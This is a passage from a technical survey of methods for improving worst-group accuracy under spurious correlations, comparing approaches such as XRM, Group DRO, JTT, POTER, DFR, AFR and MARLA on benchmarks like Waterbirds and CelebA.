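XRM beats ERM on both datasets where the core feature is complex, for instance by 0.71 to 0.37 on CMNIST. It loses on both datasets where the core feature is simple, and does worst on InverseMCOLOR, where it scores 0.40 against ERM's 0.75. The first two rows have identical pooled training data, as do the last two, so the training set can't be used to determine whether to use XRM or ERM.

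Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems in which the network should ignore the feature it learns fastest. That is a reasonable assumption for Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds and the background is easier to learn. But the assumption comes from the user's knowledge of the task and cannot be tested on the training data.

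## Retraining the whole network on inferred groups

After an algorithm flags the likely minority examples, a second network learns from them. The flagged and unflagged examples of each class form separate groups, so a two-class problem has four. Three methods are commonly used to train on these groups. Reweighting draws equally often from every group, and subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size. Both work like class balancing, with groups in place of classes. The third method is Group DRO.

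### Three rules on the same groups

Pezeshki and colleagues ran all three with human annotations and with the groups inferred by XRM. In each case they tried ten combinations of hyperparameters, kept the one with the highest WGA on validation groups from the same source, and averaged the results of ten further runs. The results in the XRM columns therefore relied on no human group annotations before the final test.

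| Dataset | Group DRO, human | Group DRO, XRM | Reweighting, human | Reweighting, XRM | Subsampling, human | Subsampling, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% | 72.1% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
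| MetaShift | 80.3% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.2% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 10.1% | 69.7% | 10.3% | 69.4% | 9.9% | 65.2% |

With XRM's groups, Group DRO is the best rule or within 0.6 points of the best on every dataset. On Waterbirds, the three rules are within a point of each other with human-annotated groups but more than ten points apart with XRM's, so the choice of rule matters more when the groups contain mistakes.

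With the groups from the blur test described above, minority images make up only 22% of the draws under reweighting. Group DRO can shift weight to the two flagged groups as long as their loss stays higher than that of the other groups. If it put half its weight on each, the minority's share would rise to 42%.

The blur test flags only 76 waterbirds, so subsampling keeps 76 images from each group, 304 in total. The expected mix is the same as under reweighting, but the 304 images include only about 67 of the 240 minority images, and only about 27 of the 184 landbirds on water. With the true groups, subsampling would keep 112 minority images. Grouping mistakes lower the minority's share under both rules, but under subsampling they also remove minority images from the training set.

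Small groups make this worse because the smallest group limits how much data remains. If the smallest of four inferred groups in CivilComments had 1,000 comments, subsampling would train on only 4,000 of more than 148,000. Reweighting reached 72.2% on CivilComments with the same groups and the same expected mix, so most of subsampling's 27.6-point deficit probably comes from the lost data.

Subsampling can fail even when the groups are correct. On MultiNLI, subsampling to the smallest human-annotated group leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs. The average result is 52.4% with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, which suggests that some runs failed completely. However, subsampling trains quickly and depends less on early stopping and strong penalties than reweighting does, as Idrissi and colleagues found with true groups. Reweighting keeps all the data and adds no settings to tune,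 while Group DRO adds a step size.

The ColorMNIST row shows that human annotations can define the wrong groups. Its two annotated environments differ in how often colour matches the label (80% and 90%), so colour remains at least 80% predictive however the two are weighted. XRM separates the digits whose colour matches their label from those whose colour contradicts it, and a network trained on equal parts of each gains nothing from colour.

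Inferred groups can be useful without matching human categories. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Pezeshki and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, using CORAL, a method that aligns the features of different environments. Accuracy on the hardest style was 72.6% for ERM, 77.7% with the true styles as environments, 77.3% with the environments XRM inferred and 71.6% with random environments. XRM's split partly followed the styles for houses but was unrelated to them for dogs. On DomainNet, which has six styles, the true labels were clearly better, with an average accuracy of 42.0%, against 35.9% for XRM and 31.7% for ERM.

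### Logit adjustment

Instead of changing how much each example counts, logit adjustment adds the shortcut's prediction to the network's output during training. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Let $h_\theta(x)_y$ be the logit for class $y$ and $z$ the value of the shortcut. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, train the model

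$$p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\propto\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\log\hat p(y\mid z)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y\mid z)$ is the proportion of training examples with shortcut value $z$ that belong to class $y$. At test time they drop the second term and predict from $h_\theta$ alone.

Suppose that 95% of the images with a water background show waterbirds. The adjustment adds $\log0.95=-0.05$ to the logit for "waterbird" and $\log0.05=-3.00$ to the logit for "landbird", so "waterbird" has a head start of 2.94. If $h_\theta$ gives both classes the same logit, the adjusted model already assigns "waterbird" a probability of 95%. Each waterbird on water then pushes its class's logit up with a strength of only 0.05, while each landbird on water pushes the other way with a strength of 0.95. Waterbirds are 19 times as common against this background, so the two effects cancel:

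$$0.95\times0.05=0.05\times0.95.$$

The background therefore gives $h_\theta$ no net push at the start. In ordinary training, both classes would start at 50%, and the net push towards "water means waterbird" would be $0.5\times(0.95-0.05)=0.45$. To classify a landbird on water correctly during training, $h_\theta$ has to use the bird itself to overcome the head start of 2.94, which is absent at test time.

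Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that the best $h_\theta$ maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, and it does not directly cover the worst group. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) connect a similar loss to group-balanced accuracy. They report an average gain of 5.5 points over earlier methods that do not use labels for the shortcut.

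When $z$ has no annotation, the predictions of a biased model can take its place. If that model assigns class $\hat y$ a probability $p_B(\hat y\mid x)$, the joint frequencies are

$$\hat p(y,\hat y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_B(\hat y\mid x_i)\,\mathbf 1[y_i=y],$$

and dividing by the total for each $\hat y$ gives $\hat p(y\mid\hat y)$. The biased model has to be wrong on the minority. If it had memorized every training label, $\hat p(y\mid\hat y)$ would be 1 for the correct class, and $h_\theta$ would have nothing left to learn. Tsirigotis and colleagues avoid this with a linear classifier on self-supervised features, which they also use to select models, as discussed below.

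Logit adjustment shares a weakness with reweighting. In the example, it lowers the margin of every minority image by 2.94 and raises that of every majority image by the same amount. These shifts are fixed, so their influence should fade if training continues until the margins are much larger.

It has an advantage when a group is missing from the training data, because there are no examples to reweight. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The training data included every shape and colour but not every combination. For example, it had red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes. Their method was the only one that consistently improved on ERM.

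### Two earlier methods and how they compare now

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains its biased and corrected networks side by side. The method is based on the paper's observation that a correlated attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. When colour was correlated with digit in the training data, a network trained to recognize the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training without the correlation. A network trained to recognize the colour reached almost 100% either way. When the digit network was trained with the correlation, its loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only once its loss on the majority was close to zero.

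The biased network exaggerates this early phase because its generalized cross-entropy loss, described above, scales each example's gradient by $p^q$. At $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its usual gradient, but one with $p=0.05$ keeps only 22%. The second network's weights depend on the ratio of the two networks' losses, so they separate the groups less well late in training. For example, if the biased network gives the correct class of a majority image a probability of 0.99 and the second network gives it 0.999, the image's weight is 0.91, even though both losses are small.

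Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% of the training digits had the colour typical of their class. Group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 59.7%.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the network's features. It first trains a regularized ERM model, then uses that model's predictions to choose which examples to compare. For each anchor example, the positives are examples of the same class for which the first model made a different prediction, and the negatives are examples of other classes for which it made the same prediction. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water.

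Let $u$, $u^+_m$ and $u^-_k$ be the feature vectors of the anchor, the positives and the negatives, scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss averages

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u^\top u^+_m/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u^\top u^+_j/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(u^\top u^-_k/\tau)}$$

over the positives, where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. With one positive, one negative and $\tau=0.5$, similarities of 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative give a loss of 1.46. Swapping them lowers it to 0.26. The full objective adds cross-entropy, so the network also learns to classify.

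Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound on the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss. The bound has one term proportional to the average distance between the features of the class's groups and another that grows as the groups get smaller. For the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, the second term alone is 0.73 times the maximum possible loss at 95% confidence, so the bound guarantees little on that dataset.

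The table compares these methods with JTT and with Group DRO on XRM's groups. The CivilComments score for Correct-n-Contrast comes from Gourabathina and colleagues. All other figures come from Pezeshki and colleagues, who took those for the three older methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Validation groups labelled | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
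| Learning from Failure | Yes | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| JTT | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Yes | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% |
| XRM with Group DRO | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |

Without annotated validation data, Learning from Failure and JTT both fall below ERM on three of the four datasets. JTT did even worse on the GRACE heart registry, where Gourabathina and colleagues measured 67.2% for JTT, 91.3% for Learning from Failure and 93.3% for ERM. Neither method is a good choice when no group labels exist. Correct-n-Contrast remains competitive on CelebA, but its scores depend on annotated validation data. Recent comparisons, including Li and colleagues', repeat its original figures, so they add no independent evidence.

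Published figures for the same method also vary. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports 83.8% for JTT on Waterbirds, three points below the original result, and several papers report 69.3% for it on CivilComments instead of 64.3%. JTT also needs the ERM model to make enough errors to upweight. *UNMASK* (2026) excluded JTT from its CivilComments tests because BERT, a pretrained text model, had an ERM error rate of only about 3%, too low for the upweighting to converge.

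### When some labels are wrong

A method that gives more weight to errors also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, because they count as errors too. Nam and colleagues noted that networks learn both randomly labelled examples and minority examples late in training.

Suppose that the first network follows the background perfectly and that random mistakes have flipped a proportion $\eta$ of the Waterbirds labels. At $\eta=0.1$, the error set contains 216 correctly labelled minority images and about 456 mislabelled majority images. The minority's share is 32%, down from 100% without noise, and at $\eta=0.3$ it is 11%. If JTT repeats each error $\lambda$ times, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones among majority images once

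$$\lambda>\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

This threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. Above it, the second network can lower its training loss by learning the reverse of the background rule.

True group labels do not solve the problem. If the groups are based on the observed class labels, then at 30% label noise the group "waterbirds on land" contains about 39 real waterbirds and 1,049 mislabelled landbirds. Group DRO would then put extra weight on a group in which 96% of the examples are mislabelled.

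Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose weights that do not depend on any model's errors. Their method, POTER, compares the training set with a reference set of validation examples. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the weight of one set onto the other. Here, the cost is the squared distance between the features of two examples, taken from a pretrained network, and examples can only move within their labelled class. The calculation gives each training example a potential $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight. POTER turns the potentials into weights,

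$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

then balances the classes, caps the largest weights and trains one network.

A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" is far from the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. A typical waterbird on water also gets little weight, because there are so many such images relative to the reference set that they compete for weight. Weights based only on the distance to the nearest reference images, without this competition, gave a WGA of 76.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for POTER. POTER's average weights imply that minority images receive about 36% of the total weight.

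The next table gives WGA after random flips in the training labels. Jo and colleagues took the figures for JTT and END from the END paper. END uses a model's uncertainty to choose examples. KNN-RAD corrects labels using neighbouring examples and then refits the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, no flips | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
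| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

JTT's collapse fits the calculation above, although a network that classified images by their background would also have a WGA near zero. POTER is clearly ahead on Waterbirds, but at 30% noise on CelebA it does about as well as END. On CivilComments, where the scarcity of toxic comments matters more than any shortcut, POTER reached 63.1% at 30% noise, about the same as KNN-RAD at 62.9%, while Group DRO fell to 50.1%.

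POTER's robustness depends on annotated validation data. None of its runs used group labels for the training set. Group DRO used them for both training and validation, and the other methods in the table used them for validation.

| Waterbirds run | Reference set | Model selection | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Both minority groups, correct class labels | WGA | 90.9% |
| 10–30% of all training labels flipped | Equal numbers of majority and minority images in each class, correct class labels | WGA | 89.4% to 85.3% |
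| 10–60% of labels flipped in the minority groups only | Both minority groups, correct class labels | WGA | 90.0% to 78.3% |
| 10–30% of reference class labels flipped | Both minority groups, noisy class labels | WGA | 87.9% to 82.5% |
| No group labels, no added noise | Whole validation set, class labels only | Average accuracy | 89.3% |

In the third run, where 60% of the minority labels were wrong, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%. But POTER's reference set for that run held 599 correctly labelled minority images, while the whole training set held 240 minority images. A smaller reference set can be enough when the training labels are clean, as about 60 images gave 89.8%.

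The run without group labels benefited from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. A validation set with the same skew as the training data would do little to steer POTER towards the minority. Jo and colleagues report results without group labels only on Waterbirds and without added noise, so this variant's robustness to wrong labels is untested.

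## Retraining only the final layer

Training a second network is often unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained with ERM has usually already learned the core feature, but its final layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. Retraining that layer on suitable data can recover much of the lost worst-group accuracy (WGA).

A classification network consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z$, and a final layer, which computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of the features, $f(x)=W^\top z+b$. Last-layer retraining keeps the extractor fixed and fits only $W$ and $b$. It takes little compute because the extractor has to process each example only once.

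### What the features already contain

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM networks on several versions of Waterbirds to find out what the networks learn about birds. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds match in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
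| Backgrounds match in 95% (standard) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Backgrounds match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On images with a grey background, even the network trained without minority images recognized birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. However, all four networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them much of what they needed to recognize birds.

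A second experiment used no pretraining. As in the work of Shah and colleagues, each image had a simple digit at the top and a harder picture below, which showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the simple digit matched the label in every training image, the networks used only that digit and had a WGA of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new linear classifier to the same features, using data in which the two halves were unrelated. This recovered high WGA for digits and clothing but fell short for vehicles. When the simple digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting the classifier worked almost perfectly for all three. A network can therefore represent a feature without using it in its predictions.

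This finding holds for only some kinds of shift. In the tests by Yang and colleagues described above, rebalancing only the classifier raised WGA by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help with attribute imbalance or unseen attributes. Last-layer retraining should therefore help more on Waterbirds and CelebA than on MultiNLI, where the problem is attribute imbalance.

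### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training set:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set.
2. From the validation set, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to this balanced set by logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy.
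4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random examples, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so each balanced set has 532. The network produces 2,048 features, enough that many different choices of final-layer weights would fit the 532 images perfectly. DFR therefore adds an $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

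DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. It roughly matched Group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%.

The examples used to train the new layer should not come from the extractor's training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing that data gave significantly worse results. A likely reason is that the extractor has memorized details of individual minority images in its training set, so a new layer can classify those images correctly while still relying on the shortcut.

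### Balancing classes instead of groups

Without group labels, the simplest substitute for DFR is to balance the held-out data by class. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compared the two methods on half of each validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no retraining | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
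| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments figures use four coarse groups instead of the usual 16, so they are not comparable with most other CivilComments figures. On average, class-balanced retraining achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing.

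The 94% makes the method look better than it is. By the same calculation, class-balanced ERM achieves 85% without retraining. On MultiNLI, retraining with balanced classes was 4.5 points worse than class-balanced ERM. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. The fairest test of the method is CelebA, where it gained 6.5 points over class-balanced ERM but stayed 13.3 points below DFR.

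LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many minority examples the new layer needs. They started with balanced groups and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others from the same class, keeping the total constant. On CelebA, they went from 92 images in each group to 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, the first 25% of the worst group's examples gave 67% of the gain over ERM. Held-out data can therefore be useful even when far from balanced.

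This suggests a method that uses only the training set. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the data, then refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. They tuned nothing, so they needed no group labels even for model selection. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments by up to 17%, but lowered it on MultiNLI. They suspect the MultiNLI network needed the 5% held out from the first stage.

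LaBonte and colleagues leave open why the split helps when both parts of the data are equally skewed. Memorization may again be part of the answer. The network could not memorize the minority examples in the held-out 5% during training, so their losses would be high and would push the last layer away from the shortcut.

### Selecting held-out examples

Class balancing does little for a minority group within a class, such as blond men. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also by LaBonte and colleagues, therefore looks for held-out examples that are likely to belong to a minority. Its most successful version compares the final ERM network with a copy saved earlier in training:

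1. Run both networks on the held-out examples, which do not need class labels yet.
2. Measure how much the two networks' predicted probabilities differ for each example, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Select the $n$ examples with the largest differences and obtain class labels for them.
4. Fine-tune the ERM network's last layer on these examples with balanced classes, starting from its existing weights.

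An early network may classify a waterbird on land by its background, while the final network has partly learned to use the bird, so their predictions differ. Comparing their predictions also works if the early network is less biased. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, which violates the assumption behind Just Train Twice (JTT) that an early network makes most of the minority errors. SELF reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy on this dataset when it selected examples by disagreement, but 62.7% when it selected the final network's errors.

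SELF with disagreement reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. It needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, in some cases for only 20 examples. Selecting examples at random gave 80.2% on CelebA, 6.5 points above class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data, though the runs with random selection varied by 6.4 points. Much of SELF's gain may therefore come from fine-tuning gently on few examples, or from choosing $n$ and other settings with group labels, which class-balanced retraining did not use.

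EVaLS, from *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), avoids group labels for model selection as well. It splits the validation data into two parts, selects examples from the first part by their loss under the ERM network, and fits a new last layer to them. An algorithm divides the second part into environments, and EVaLS keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst environment. Gourabathina and colleagues measured a WGA of 80.7% for EVaLS on Waterbirds but only 58.3% on CelebA, about the same as ERM.

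### Weighting held-out examples

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps every held-out example and gives more weight to those that the ERM network predicts badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training set until it converges. They then refit the last layer on the remaining 20% with weights

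$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. At $\gamma=0$, this is ordinary class balancing. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ has about 63 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p=0.99$. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight each, without any group labels. A penalty $\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_2^2$ keeps the new layer $\phi$ close to the old one $\hat\phi$, so that it does not sacrifice the majority.

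With settings chosen by WGA, AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It needed few group labels. On Waterbirds, five annotated validation images were enough for almost the full gain, whereas DFR overfitted when trained on so few and did worse than ERM.

CelebA shows a limit of the approach. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy and outnumber blond men by about 16 to one, so they receive most of the extra weight. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little influence, while a large one lowers accuracy for people without blond hair. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it still could not balance the groups. With the true groups, the same last-layer retraining reached 86%. Any method that weights examples using only their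 class and the first model's predictions has the same limit.

Evidential Alignment also weights held-out examples, but uses an estimate of uncertainty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, first train a last layer that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The values $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. Little total evidence means high uncertainty:

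$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)}.$$

The last layer is then retrained with balanced classes and a penalty for moving away from its first version. Correctly classified examples have weight 1 and misclassified ones have weight $u$.

Ye and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to misclassified examples, but the formula does the opposite. Each $\alpha_k$ is at least 1, so $u$ cannot exceed 1. If the model has evidence of 8 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird", a waterbird on land gets a weight of $2/10=0.2$. Confident mistakes on minority examples therefore get less weight than correct predictions. This could protect against wrong labels, but it does not explain a gain in WGA, which more likely comes from class balancing and held-out data.

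Ye and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy and report 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA and 74.5% on MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues used the same selection rule but obtained only 78.9%, 65.7% and 65.6%, so the published gains may depend on details of the implementation or the data split.

### When group annotations are noisy

Group labels can also be available but unreliable. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed last-layer retraining when a proportion $p$ of the attribute labels is wrong and the class labels are correct. Suppose there are two equally large classes, each with a minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the whole dataset. The share that appears to belong to each minority group is then

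$$(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right).$$

With $\pi_0=2.5\%$ and $p=5\%$, the two terms are equal, so half of each apparent minority group consists of majority examples. After balancing by these labels, true minority examples make up about 25% of the data instead of 50%, and with 10% noise they make up 16%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that when groups have the same symmetric spread around their averages, discarding data and reweighting lead to the same WGA, which falls to that of ERM as $p$ approaches 50%.

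Their alternative, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), ignores the attribute labels. It fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, so the classifier uses only a few of them. On skewed data, these are likely to be the shortcut. RAD treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority, gives them extra weight and fits a new last layer to all the data. Stromberg and colleagues report that RAD beat methods that use the annotations on several datasets once 5% of the annotations were wrong. They still assume a small, correctly annotated set for choosing hyperparameters.

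### Removing misleading features

Instead of changing the weights of examples, NeuronTune removes some of the features. For each feature $i$ and class $y$, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compare its typical size in misclassified and correctly classified examples of that class:

$$\delta_i^y=\operatorname{median}\big(|z_i|:\text{misclassified}\big)-\operatorname{median}\big(|z_i|:\text{correct}\big).$$

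A positive value means the feature tends to be larger when the network makes a mistake. A feature that responds to forest, for example, would be larger for images of waterbirds that the network misclassifies than for those it classifies correctly. NeuronTune sets every feature with a positive score for any class to zero, then retrains the last layer with balanced classes. It repeats both steps and selects a model by the total size of the scores, so it needs no group labels.

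The table shows WGA with different data for computing the scores. The first three versions retrain the last layer on the training set.

| Data for the scores | Features removed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Yes | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Validation set | Yes | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| Validation set | No | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% |
| Half the validation set, the other half for retraining | Yes | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% |

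Removing features accounts for 29 points of the result on CelebA, but only if the scores come from data that the network has not trained on. The features also have to be removed completely. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied them by 0.2 instead of zero, WGA on CelebA fell from 87.3% to 71.5%, slightly below the result with no change to the features. The new layer can compensate for a smaller feature with a larger weight, but not for one that is always zero.

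Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most features mix core and spurious information, so removing one can also discard something useful.

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles replaces the final classifier with an ensemble that has several prototypes (representative points in feature space) for each class. Different prototypes can represent different groups within a class. In a comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy without group labels is 91.0% on Waterbirds, 81.9% on CelebA and 69.3% on MultiNLI.

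### MARLA: a restricted correction

MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), by Gourabathina and colleagues, combines weighting with a limit on how the last layer may change. It leaves the original layer in place and adds a small correction to its logits. Like AFR, it trains the network on 80% of the training set and adapts it on the other 20%:

1. For each held-out example, compute a misclassification score, which is the probability the ERM network assigns to the wrong classes:

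$$u_i=1-p_{y_i}.$$

2. Turn the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma u_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\gamma u_j)}.$$

3. Compute the weighted average of the feature vectors, $\bar z=\sum_i\mu_i z_i$, and their weighted covariance:

$$\Sigma_w=\sum_i\mu_i(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top.$$

4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w$ with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a matrix $V_k$. These are the directions in which the weighted features vary most.
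5. Add a correction to the original logits $f(x)$ that depends only on those directions:

$$f_{\mathrm{MARLA}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z.$$

6. Start with $A=0$, so that the predictions are at first unchanged, and fit $A$ by minimizing the loss with the same weights:

$$\min_A\sum_i\mu_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i)+A^\top V_k^\top z_i,\,y_i\big).$$

The weights can increase the variance along the direction that separates a minority from the majority. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the examples, and its average features differ from the majority's by a distance $\Delta$ in some direction. If the minority has a share $m$ of the total weight, this difference adds $m(1-m)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction, which is $0.0475\,\Delta^2$ without weighting. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority ones, setting $\gamma=3.3$ gives each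 minority example about 19 times as much weight as a majority example. The minority then has about half the total weight, and the contribution rises to $0.25\,\Delta^2$. A direction that ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would miss can therefore be among the top $k$.

The correction is equivalent to replacing the last layer's weights $W$ with $W+V_kA$, so it cannot change how the layer responds to features in any direction outside $V_k$. With 2,048 features, two classes and $k=5$, MARLA fits 10 numbers, whereas a full last layer has more than 4,000. Gourabathina and colleagues choose the $k$ with the best validation score among values for which the top $k$ directions account for 50% to 90% of the weighted variance. When no group labels exist, that score is worst-class accuracy.

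In experiments on synthetic data with $K$ minority groups, each of which needed a correction in a different direction, worst-group accuracy (WGA) recovered only when the correction's rank $k$ reached $K$. Corrections along the top directions of ordinary PCA did not help at any rank, because those directions mostly reflected noise and variation within the majority.

An ablation on real data compared MARLA with a version that could change the whole last layer, both without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) and its standard deviation over three runs.

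| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| MARLA, low-rank correction | 90.1% ± 0.1 | 75.3% ± 0.4 |
| Full-rank version | 82.0% ± 4.5 | 56.4% ± 9.1 |
| ERM | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 41.7% ± 3.4 |

The low-rank correction had the higher WGA on all five datasets tested, and on these two its WGA also varied much less between runs. The ERM figures are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so the comparison between the two ranks is better controlled than the comparison with ERM. The ablation does not show whether low rank is the best restriction, because a penalty such as AFR's also limits how much the layer can change.

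The next table lists the results that each method's developers report. A later section gives MARLA's comparisons under different levels of group knowledge.

| Method | Data used to adapt the last layer | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation | Training and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Class-balanced retraining | Validation | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
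| SELF | Validation | Selection | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| AFR | Held-out training data | Selection | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| NeuronTune | Training, with scores from validation | None | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| Evidential Alignment | Validation | None | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| MARLA | Held-out training data | None | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% |

The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which raises the scores of methods that adapt to it. AFR and MARLA adapt to data as skewed as the training set, so their scores of about 90% are stronger evidence that they can find a minority group. On CelebA, MARLA uses no group labels but does about as well as AFR, which uses them for tuning.

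### When retraining the last layer fails

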